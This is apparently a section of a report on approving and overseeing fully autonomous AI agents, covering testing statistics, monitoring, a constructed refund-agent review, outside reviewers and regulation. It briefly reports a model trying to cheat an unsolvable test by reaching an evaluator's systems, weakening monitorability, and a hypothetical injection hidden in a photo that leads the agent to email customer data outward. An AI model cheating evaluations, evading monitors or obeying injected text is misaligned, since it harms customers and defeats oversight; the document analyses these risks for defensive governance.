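A zero-tolerance floor may rule out an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it would replace. If reviewers set such floors for everything, no agent will pass and managers will start granting waivers. Floors make most sense for harms that the organisation or its customers could not recover from. For a wrong $25 refund, a limit on the error rate is enough.

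### How much testing a claim needs

Hsu and colleagues leave open how many times to repeat a test. For an agent that makes no errors in testing, a short calculation gives a minimum. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

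Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the error rate, is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. An agent that gets one case in 100 wrong would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 runs without an error.

Errors during testing raise the number of runs needed.

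| Errors in the test | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Runs needed to support a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | About 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | About 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | About 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | About 775 |

Developers who fix the cause of an error have changed the agent, so they should restart the count on new cases. Reviewers also need to know how many attempts there have been. If developers test an agent with a 1% error rate on ten sets of 300 cases, there is about a 40% chance that it will complete at least one set without an error, so reporting only the successful attempt would be misleading.

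The bound depends on assumptions that real tests often break:

- **The cases must resemble the real work.** Claims from a quiet month say little about the week after Christmas.
- **The cases must be independent.** Running 60 claims five times each produces 300 results. If the agent's errors depend entirely on the claim, these are worth only 60 trials, and the upper bound is 5%. Repeated runs are good for measuring consistency but cannot replace a wider range of cases.
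- **The tests must have correct answers.** Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.
- **Someone must notice the failures.** The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its counts of cheating by models as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some cases. If the retailer's checker catches only 80% of errors, 300 apparently clean runs support a bound of 1.25%.
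- **The agent must stay the same.** It should also behave as it would at work, which is hard to guarantee if a model can recognise a test.

The formula's assumptions don't hold for attacks, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. None of the 720 attacks that Anthropic commissioned against auto mode succeeded, which the formula would turn into an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. But once somebody finds an attack that works, they can use it every time.

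Testing is an impractical way to show that a severe failure is very rare. If the retailer wanted evidence that its agent leaks the customer database less than once in a million claims, it would need three million trials without a leak, which would take more than 27 years at 300 claims a day. Removing the agent's access to the database is much easier. Engineers can inspect and test a payment cap or a missing permission directly, because ordinary software enforces these limits and should respond the same way whatever the model does. A sensible safety claim relies on such limits to rule out severe failures and uses statistical evidence only for mild ones.

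### How far to rely on monitoring

An L5 agent can take more actions than people have time to read, so organisations often have another AI model monitor it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the monitor reads both the agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent uses to plan them.

Monitoring is becoming a weaker safeguard. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a May 2026 report that drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might degrade as models improve. AISI then used its pre-release tests of new models to track the properties that make models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds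 that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of their effectiveness and limits.

A small drop in a monitor's catch rate can mean many more missed errors. If the rate falls from 95% to 80%, the monitor misses 20% of errors instead of 5%, or four times as many. A catch rate that the retailer measured with one model may not hold for the next.

The finding concerns the most advanced models, and it does not measure how many more errors ordinary businesses will miss. A refund agent with four tools and a payment cap has few ways to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The finding matters more for agents with broad access, such as those that maintain a company's servers.

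Reviewers should calculate the worst case with the monitor switched off. If the result is unacceptable, the organisation needs a tighter limit on what the agent can do, because approval would otherwise depend on a monitor that is becoming less effective. Reviewers should also prefer monitoring that checks results. For example, a program that compares each refund with the order and the courier's records works equally well whether or not anyone can follow the agent's reasoning.

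Conventional security can help too. AISI describes a test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

### A constructed review of the refund agent

The following example review and its figures are invented. The retailer's agent runs at L4, and the retailer asks to move all 300 daily claims to L5.

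The reviewers first ask what L5 would add. During office hours it would add very little, because the agent already pays small refunds without asking and a worker handles the rest. On nights and weekends, when nobody is working, about 40 claims a day arrive for damaged items worth up to $100, and 15 of them get stuck because a photo is unclear or a card rejects the payment. Clearing those 15 takes staff two hours each working morning and costs $60. At L5 the agent could ask the customer for a better photo, offer store credit, or refuse the claim. The reviewers reject L5 for all claims and consider it only for these 40, which ordinary software, not the agent, will select.

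The permissions fail because the agent's credential opens the whole customer table, although the policy lets it read only the order in question, and its email tool accepts any address. In one of 200 attack tests, these permissions let the agent follow small text in a photo of a cracked plate and email recent orders to an outside address. The agent behaves well in the other 199, but a 99.5% success rate is not enough because the retailer has set a minimum requirement that no customer's data may reach anyone else.

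The retailer replaces the credential with one that opens a single order at a time, and the email tool with one that sends a fixed letter to the customer on that order. In the repeat test, one attack still gets the agent to try to send out another customer's data, but the agent has no such data to send and no way to enter an address. Hsu and colleagues' examples include floors that an agent fails merely by attempting a prohibited action. These reviewers accept the result because their floor concerns data that gets out, and they record the attempt as an open finding.

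The payment system limits the agent to $100 a claim and $1,500 a day, and the agent's credentials don't allow it to change either limit. The longest gap between staff checks is a long weekend that touches five calendar days, so in the worst case the agent could wrongly pay $7,500 before anyone looked, which the retailer can afford.

The next check is reliability. The retailer has set a limit of 2% on wrong decisions, which would cost about $20 a day at an average of $25 a claim. An investigator establishes the right answer for 300 randomly chosen past claims, and the agent gets one wrong. The upper bound on its error rate is about 1.6%, so the agent passes. But only 30 of the 300 claims were in a language other than English. The agent made no errors on those 30, but with so few claims, its error rate on them could still be as high as about 10%. Staff therefore keep handling non-English claims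 until the agent has decided about 150 of them correctly in tests.

The agent does badly on cases outside the boundary. It should lock any claim that mentions an injury and leave it for staff to find when they return, but it pays and closes four of 50 such claims in a test. The payments do little harm, but the retailer could miss a report of a dangerous kettle. The retailer adds a software filter that sends these claims to staff before the agent sees them. In a new set of 60, the filter catches 57 and the agent locks the other three. Because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, staff will also search the closed claims each working morning.

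The drills turn up two more problems. The off switch stops the agent within seconds, but 14 queued payments still go out, so the retailer now holds every payment for an hour and makes the switch stop queued payments too. Staff find all the planted overpayments by the next working day but none of the planted refusals, so the retailer adds a link for contacting a person to every refusal letter and has staff recheck 20 refusals a week. Both fixes work when the reviewers repeat the drills. An outsider can explain 20 sample decisions from the logs, and the head of customer service, who can switch the agent off, agrees to be accountable for it.

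The reviewers then calculate the net gain. Full autonomy saves $300 of staff time a week. Rechecking refusals costs $60, and errors at the 2% limit would cost $140, which leaves $100 a week. One worst-case loss of $7,500 would cancel out 75 weeks of savings. The actual error rate is probably lower than 2%, and some customers get an answer 12 hours sooner, but the margin is small.

They approve a much narrower claim than the retailer submitted, and only for a limited period. At L5, outside office hours, the agent may settle English-language claims for damaged items worth up to $100, under the payment limits, the one-hour hold and the other controls they tested. It may read the order in question, pay or refuse the claim, offer store credit, and send the fixed letter. Everything else, including the $900 laptop, stays at L4.

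One reviewer dissents because refunds are not fully reversible and $100 a week is a poor reason to make an exception. The majority reply that software caps the loss, the retailer bears it, and staff can correct a wrong refusal by paying the customer later. Both positions are reasonable. If the agent saved ten minutes a day instead of two hours, the dissenter would clearly be right.

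## Who should approve full autonomy, and when approval should lapse

In the hypothetical review, the head of customer service agreed to be accountable for the refund agent. Their department would save $300 a week in staff time if the agent ran at L5, which is a good reason to have someone else decide whether to allow that.

A governance review is formal when it has five features:

- The reviewers can refuse, and the team that wants to deploy the agent can't go ahead without them.
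- At least one reviewer is independent of that team, so their pay and targets don't depend on the launch.
- The reviewers write down their decision, with the operating boundary, the evidence, the open findings and any dissent.
- A named person with the power to switch the agent off accepts the remaining risk.
- The approval ends on a stated date unless the reviewers renew it.

The power to refuse is probably the easiest of these to lose. If the deploying team issues the agent's credentials, it can ignore a refusal. The retailer could instead have its IT department issue the L5 credentials only after receiving a signed approval, and set them to expire on the same day as the approval. Hsu and colleagues include such time-limited credentials in their catalogue of controls.

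Reviewers from outside the team are independent, but they know less about the work. A reviewer from the finance department may not know that one courier depot marks parcels as delivered too early. The team should therefore supply evidence and answer questions, but it should not have a vote.

### Three proposals

Reavis would require more senior approval for more autonomous systems. On the Cloud Security Alliance's scale, a business owner could approve a Level 1 system, a manager and the security team Level 2, and a formal review board Level 3. Level 4 would need an executive's authorisation and a documented acceptance of risk. Reviews would also become more frequent, from perhaps once a year at Level 1 to once a week at Level 4. The weekly review is lighter than a new approval because it checks only that monitoring works, that nobody has missed an anomaly and that the accepted risk is still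 acceptable.

This scheme usefully makes a team persuade more senior people as it asks for more autonomy. But seniority does not guarantee independence. An executive who has promised the board savings may be less willing to refuse than a security engineer. The level of autonomy is also a poor guide to the stakes. For example, an agent that prepares wire transfers for one-click approval would need only a business owner's approval and a yearly review. Who approves an agent should depend on the worst harm it could cause as well as its level of autonomy.

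Hsu and colleagues focus on the quality of the evidence. Their Agent Reliability Profile can have one of three assurance levels:

| Assurance level | What happens | What the firm can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | Software compiles the firm's documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result. Nobody runs the agent. | This is what we believe we have deployed |
| 2, validated | The firm tests its own agent in its own environment | We found no critical control failure under the conditions we tested |
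| 3, verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the same tests there | Someone other than us found the same |

A firm can reach different levels for the autonomy tier, the setting, the actions and the controls. The headline level is the lowest of the four, so a firm can't use one impressive test to cover a gap elsewhere. If an outside firm tests the refund agent's permissions but the retailer only asserts which claims the agent will receive, the headline level is 1.

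An asserted profile may be enough for an inventory of agents, but it is too weak for L5 because the firm may be wrong about what it has deployed. The constructed review would reach Level 2 at most, since the retailer ran its own tests. Even Level 3 has a weakness for now, because Hsu and colleagues have not settled what qualifies an assessor, which conflicts of interest should exclude one, or whether anyone should check a sample of assessors' work.

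Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue an autonomy certificate, which states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications and environment. The issuer could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer then runs private tests and either grants the certificate or asks for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

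Certificates are most useful below the top level. A hospital could use an L3 certificate in its safety argument as evidence that an agent consults its user. An L5 certificate would give the hospital almost no information, because no agent can exceed the top of the scale. Someone would still have to decide whether L5 is acceptable for the work.

The proposals are compatible because they address different questions. The retailer could use Reavis's scheme to choose who decides and a profile to organise the evidence. It could also ask its vendor for a certificate showing that the L4 version of the agent waits for approval.

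### What an outside reviewer adds

METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, recently assessed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. This work shows what outsiders can contribute and what can get in their way. METR was not deciding whether a particular agent could run at L5, but an outside reviewer of an agent would face similar problems of access and publication.

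Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

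The reviewers therefore accepted the company's conclusion but changed the main reason for it, which affects how long the conclusion can last. Strong safeguards might also have covered the next model, but if the risk was low because the model's capability was limited, a more capable model calls for a new assessment.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence in the report, but could not search the company's records for any evidence the report omitted. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it did neither.

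Outside review can change a company's case about risk. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version.

METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six-member team can publish its conclusions without a company veto.

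METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An organisation that relies only on its own assessment could miss such a disagreement or settle it in its own favour.

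Readers outside the company still can't check much of this work. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) alongside the review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers. METR could state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much the findings rely on evidence they can't see.

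Some critics doubt that this arrangement is a real check. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

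The October terms address part of this criticism, because Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions. But METR cannot stop a deployment. It can only add evidence and public pressure by publishing its view.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might undermine human control. An outside reviewer of the refund agent has a much easier job, because someone with the agent's credentials can test in an afternoon whether it can pay more than $100 per claim.

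An organisation that hires an outside reviewer should give them access to the running system and its logs, as well as the team's summary. The reviewer should report directly to the people who will decide on approval, and be free to state what they could not see. Those people should answer each serious finding in writing, because otherwise they can ignore a critical report.

### What should void an approval

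Approval covers the deployment the reviewers examined, and it no longer applies once that deployment changes in a way that could affect the result of their review.

| Change | What reviewers no longer know | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or new software around it | How the agent behaves | Tests of reliability, boundaries and attacks |
| New tool, or a new agent to delegate to | How much harm it could do | Permission tests and the worst-case calculation |
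| Broader credentials | What it can reach | The same |
| New setting, such as another country or product line | Whether the old test cases resemble the work | Reliability tests on new cases, and the legal check |
| New owner | Whether anyone accepts the risk | The signature, and a drill with the off switch |
| Removed or weakened control | Whether the worst case still holds | Every check that relied on the control |

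Correcting a spelling mistake in the refund agent's standard letter should not trigger a new review. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void a profile, changes that require some retesting and changes that have no effect. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster renewal after a minor update. The deploying team should not be the only judge of what is minor, since it has the most to gain from classifying a change that way. Hsu and colleagues still list which changes require a full new evaluation as an open research question.

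Software can detect some of the changes that should end an approval by comparing the running configuration with the approved one. Hsu and colleagues describe a bank's agent for resolving payment problems, whose profile lists a new model version as an event that voids it. When the vendor releases one, the system suspends the profile until someone retests the agent, and the governance committee sees the suspension the same day. This works only if the bank can detect the new version, so its contract should require notice of updates or let the bank stay on a fixed version.

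Comparing configurations can't detect changes in the outside world, such as a new kind of refund fraud, so the approval also needs an expiry date. In both of Hsu and colleagues' worked examples, the claim lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. If an unnoticed change is equally likely on any day and the renewal always catches it, the change goes undetected for about two weeks on average with monthly renewals and six months with yearly ones.

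Frequent renewal can cost more than full autonomy saves. If the retailer has to check 300 new claims for each renewal, at five minutes a claim, each renewal takes 25 hours and costs $750 at $30 an hour. The refund agent's net saving is only about $430 a month. The retailer could have software check permissions and limits every day, and repeat the full test every three months or after a material change. L5 isn't worthwhile if even this schedule costs more than it saves.

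### What should lower the level at once

Some events are too urgent for reviewers to meet first. The organisation should lower the agent's autonomy immediately when:

- a prohibited action succeeds
- a limit, log or monitor that the approval relied on stops working
- the running configuration differs from the approved one
- a security incident may involve the agent or its credentials
- nobody who can switch the agent off is available.

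Any trained employee on duty should be able to lower an agent's autonomy level without asking permission, but only the reviewers should be able to raise it again. Software can also lower it automatically. Reavis suggests that an agent at Level 3 on his scale might drop to Level 1, where a person approves every action, if it behaves unusually or works in an especially sensitive context.

The lower level has to require a person to review the action that is going wrong before the agent takes it. If the refund agent starts paying false $60 claims, moving it from L5 to L4 would not help, because at L4 it still pays anything up to $200 without approval. The retailer would need to hold all payments or require approval for each one.

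A sudden drop in autonomy can also lead staff to approve claims reflexively again, if all 300 daily claims need a decision at once. The retailer should decide in advance how many claims staff can review properly and leave the rest in a queue. If waiting would cause serious harm, the organisation needs trained people on call before it grants L5.

### What is law and what is guidance

The official documents that bear on these decisions differ greatly in force.

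| Document | Status | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law, with its application postponed | High-risk AI systems |
| Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* | Voluntary guidance | Organisations that deploy agents |
| SR 26-2 | Supervisory guidance | US banks, but not their agentic AI |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding policy within the US Defense Department | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |

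Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Where appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, and the Act's creditworthiness category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

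Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A company planning a deployment should check these dates against the published amendment.

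Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, and Hsu and colleagues point out that the Act does not define a scale of autonomy. An L5 agent that decides loan applications could still have trouble complying, because its user cannot override one decision while the agent continues with the rest. A bank might argue that its staff can reverse decisions afterwards, but that argument is weaker where the harm becomes permanent before anyone acts.

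Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its framework in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users take responsibility for how they use the agent. It also recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions. Organisations can depart from this advice without breaking the law, but it would be sensible to record why.

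Hsu and colleagues report that in July 2026 the country's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, worked with industry partners to publish *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, a reference model for enforcing such limits. In the model, software checks an agent's identity, delegated authority and risk limits before each action goes ahead. These checks can enforce an approved boundary, but people still have to set that boundary.

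US banks have less specific guidance. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies issued SR 26-2, which leaves generative and agentic AI outside model risk management, the established practice of validating and monitoring the models a bank relies on. Hsu, a former acting head of one of those agencies, and colleagues explain that the agencies instead direct banks to the banks' own broader risk-management practices. A bank therefore still has to manage the risk of its agents, but it has no agreed template. Hsu and colleagues see a "vacuum" in supervisory expectations, which their own proposal would partly fill.

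Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of most autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Under the January 2023 version, three senior defence officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must do so again before the military fields it. The directive exempts some systems, including certain human-supervised defences against sudden attacks on ships and bases, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

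The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and leaves officials to decide what is appropriate. It does not require a person to approve every shot. The decisions are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell how often reviewers refuse approval or how thoroughly they question proposals.

Companies could usefully copy this timing, with one early review and another once the agent is built. A team that has spent a year building an L5 agent will press hard for approval, and reviewers may hesitate to waste the money. An early review can reject the idea before much money has been spent, so the later one can concentrate on whether the finished agent meets the conditions.

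The written decision should separate legal duties from voluntary standards, because a manager can accept a financial risk or a departure from guidance, but no one in the company can waive a legal duty.

### Review that is slow or becomes paperwork

A slow review usually costs less than it appears to, because the agent can keep working at L4 in the meantime. If the refund agent's review takes six weeks, the retailer loses about $600 in net savings. Delay is a stronger objection when L4 is impossible, as in card-fraud screening, or when waiting leaves a known danger in place. For such cases, an organisation could allow a temporary approval that tightly limits losses and expires within days.

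Reviews can also vary with the stakes. The following arrangement combines the proposals, though the intervals are a matter of judgement.

| L5 deployment | Who decides | Minimum evidence | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment with no real data | The environment's owner, under a standing approval | An automatic check of the isolation | Until the environment changes |
| Reversible, low-consequence work | The business owner and one independent reviewer, who must agree | The firm's own tests | Six months |
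| An exception for capped but irreversible work | A review board | The firm's own tests, with a sample repeated by people outside the team | Three months |
| Work that could seriously harm outsiders | An executive, if a review board has not refused | Independent tests | One month |

The risk that review turns into paperwork is harder to deal with. Reviewers face many of the same pressures as a support worker with 300 claims. If a board approves every application, the applicants may all be excellent, or the board may not be reading the applications. Reavis estimates, from conversations and industry surveys, that most organisations deploying agents have no formal classification of autonomy levels. Introducing a new form would not give them the skills to assess a completed one.

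An organisation can test its board the way it tests an approval gate. It could submit an application with a planted fault, such as a credential that grants more access than the policy allows, and see whether the reviewers find it. It should also track how often the board narrows or refuses a request, and whether later incidents involve problems the board could have seen.

Hsu and colleagues apply a similar standard to their own proposal. They would count the testing stage as a success if it produced findings that surprised the firm, such as controls that are documented but not in place. If even the asserted profiles prove expensive to produce or do not help anyone make decisions, their plan lets firms stop there. No published results yet show whether the profiles meet this standard.

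### Thousands of agents on one platform

Reviewing each agent individually becomes impractical when ordinary employees can build them. If each of the 20,000 BNY employees building agents made just one, and each review took four hours, the first round would take 80,000 hours, or about 44 people working for a year. Renewing every approval monthly would take more than 500 people.

A bank can instead review the shared platform thoroughly and set limits that no agent on it can exceed. For example, the platform might let agents read internal documents and draft replies, but block payments, external messages and changes to permissions. Employees could then build agents within those limits without a separate meeting for each one. Any agent that needed more, including L5 for work with real consequences, would have its own review.

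The ceiling has to be a property of the software. Besides the maximum autonomy tier and the closed register of tools, Hsu and colleagues would require the platform to have:

- a defined gate for any exception to the maximum tier
- a permanent record of what each session was able to do
- technical barriers between data that belong to different contexts
- version control
- a map of which agents depend on which components.

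An independent assessor could verify the platform once, and most agents on it could keep asserted profiles, which take little work to produce. If 1% of the 20,000 agents needed their own four-hour review, the first round would take 800 hours.

But the ceiling only limits what the agents can do. Hsu and colleagues stress that the platform's profile does not cover whether any particular agent does its job well. If staff send an agent's draft replies without reading them, the agent could stay within every limit and still give thousands of customers the wrong appeal deadline.

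Testing alone can't show that the ceiling always holds. If testers run 3,000 independent sessions without a breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. With 20,000 agents each running one session a day, that rate would mean up to about 20 breaches a day. Hsu and colleagues therefore rely mainly on how engineers design and build the platform's controls, and use attacks to look for a case where the ceiling fails. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to run such tests across a large population of agents.

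The platform also concentrates risk, because one breach would void every profile that depends on it. A bank might have to suspend 20,000 agents at once, at great expense, so managers would have a strong reason to describe a breach as something less serious. The bank can reduce that pressure by deciding beforehand what counts as a breach and which restricted mode the agents will enter. When a single tool changes, the bank can use the map of dependencies to retest only the agents that use it.

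Even a sound platform can't cover agents that run outside it. An employee who finds the autonomy ceiling inconvenient might connect a personal AI subscription to the company's email without registering the agent or having it reviewed. The company can block unknown software from its systems and make the approved route quicker than the alternatives, but it will probably still have some agents it doesn't know about.
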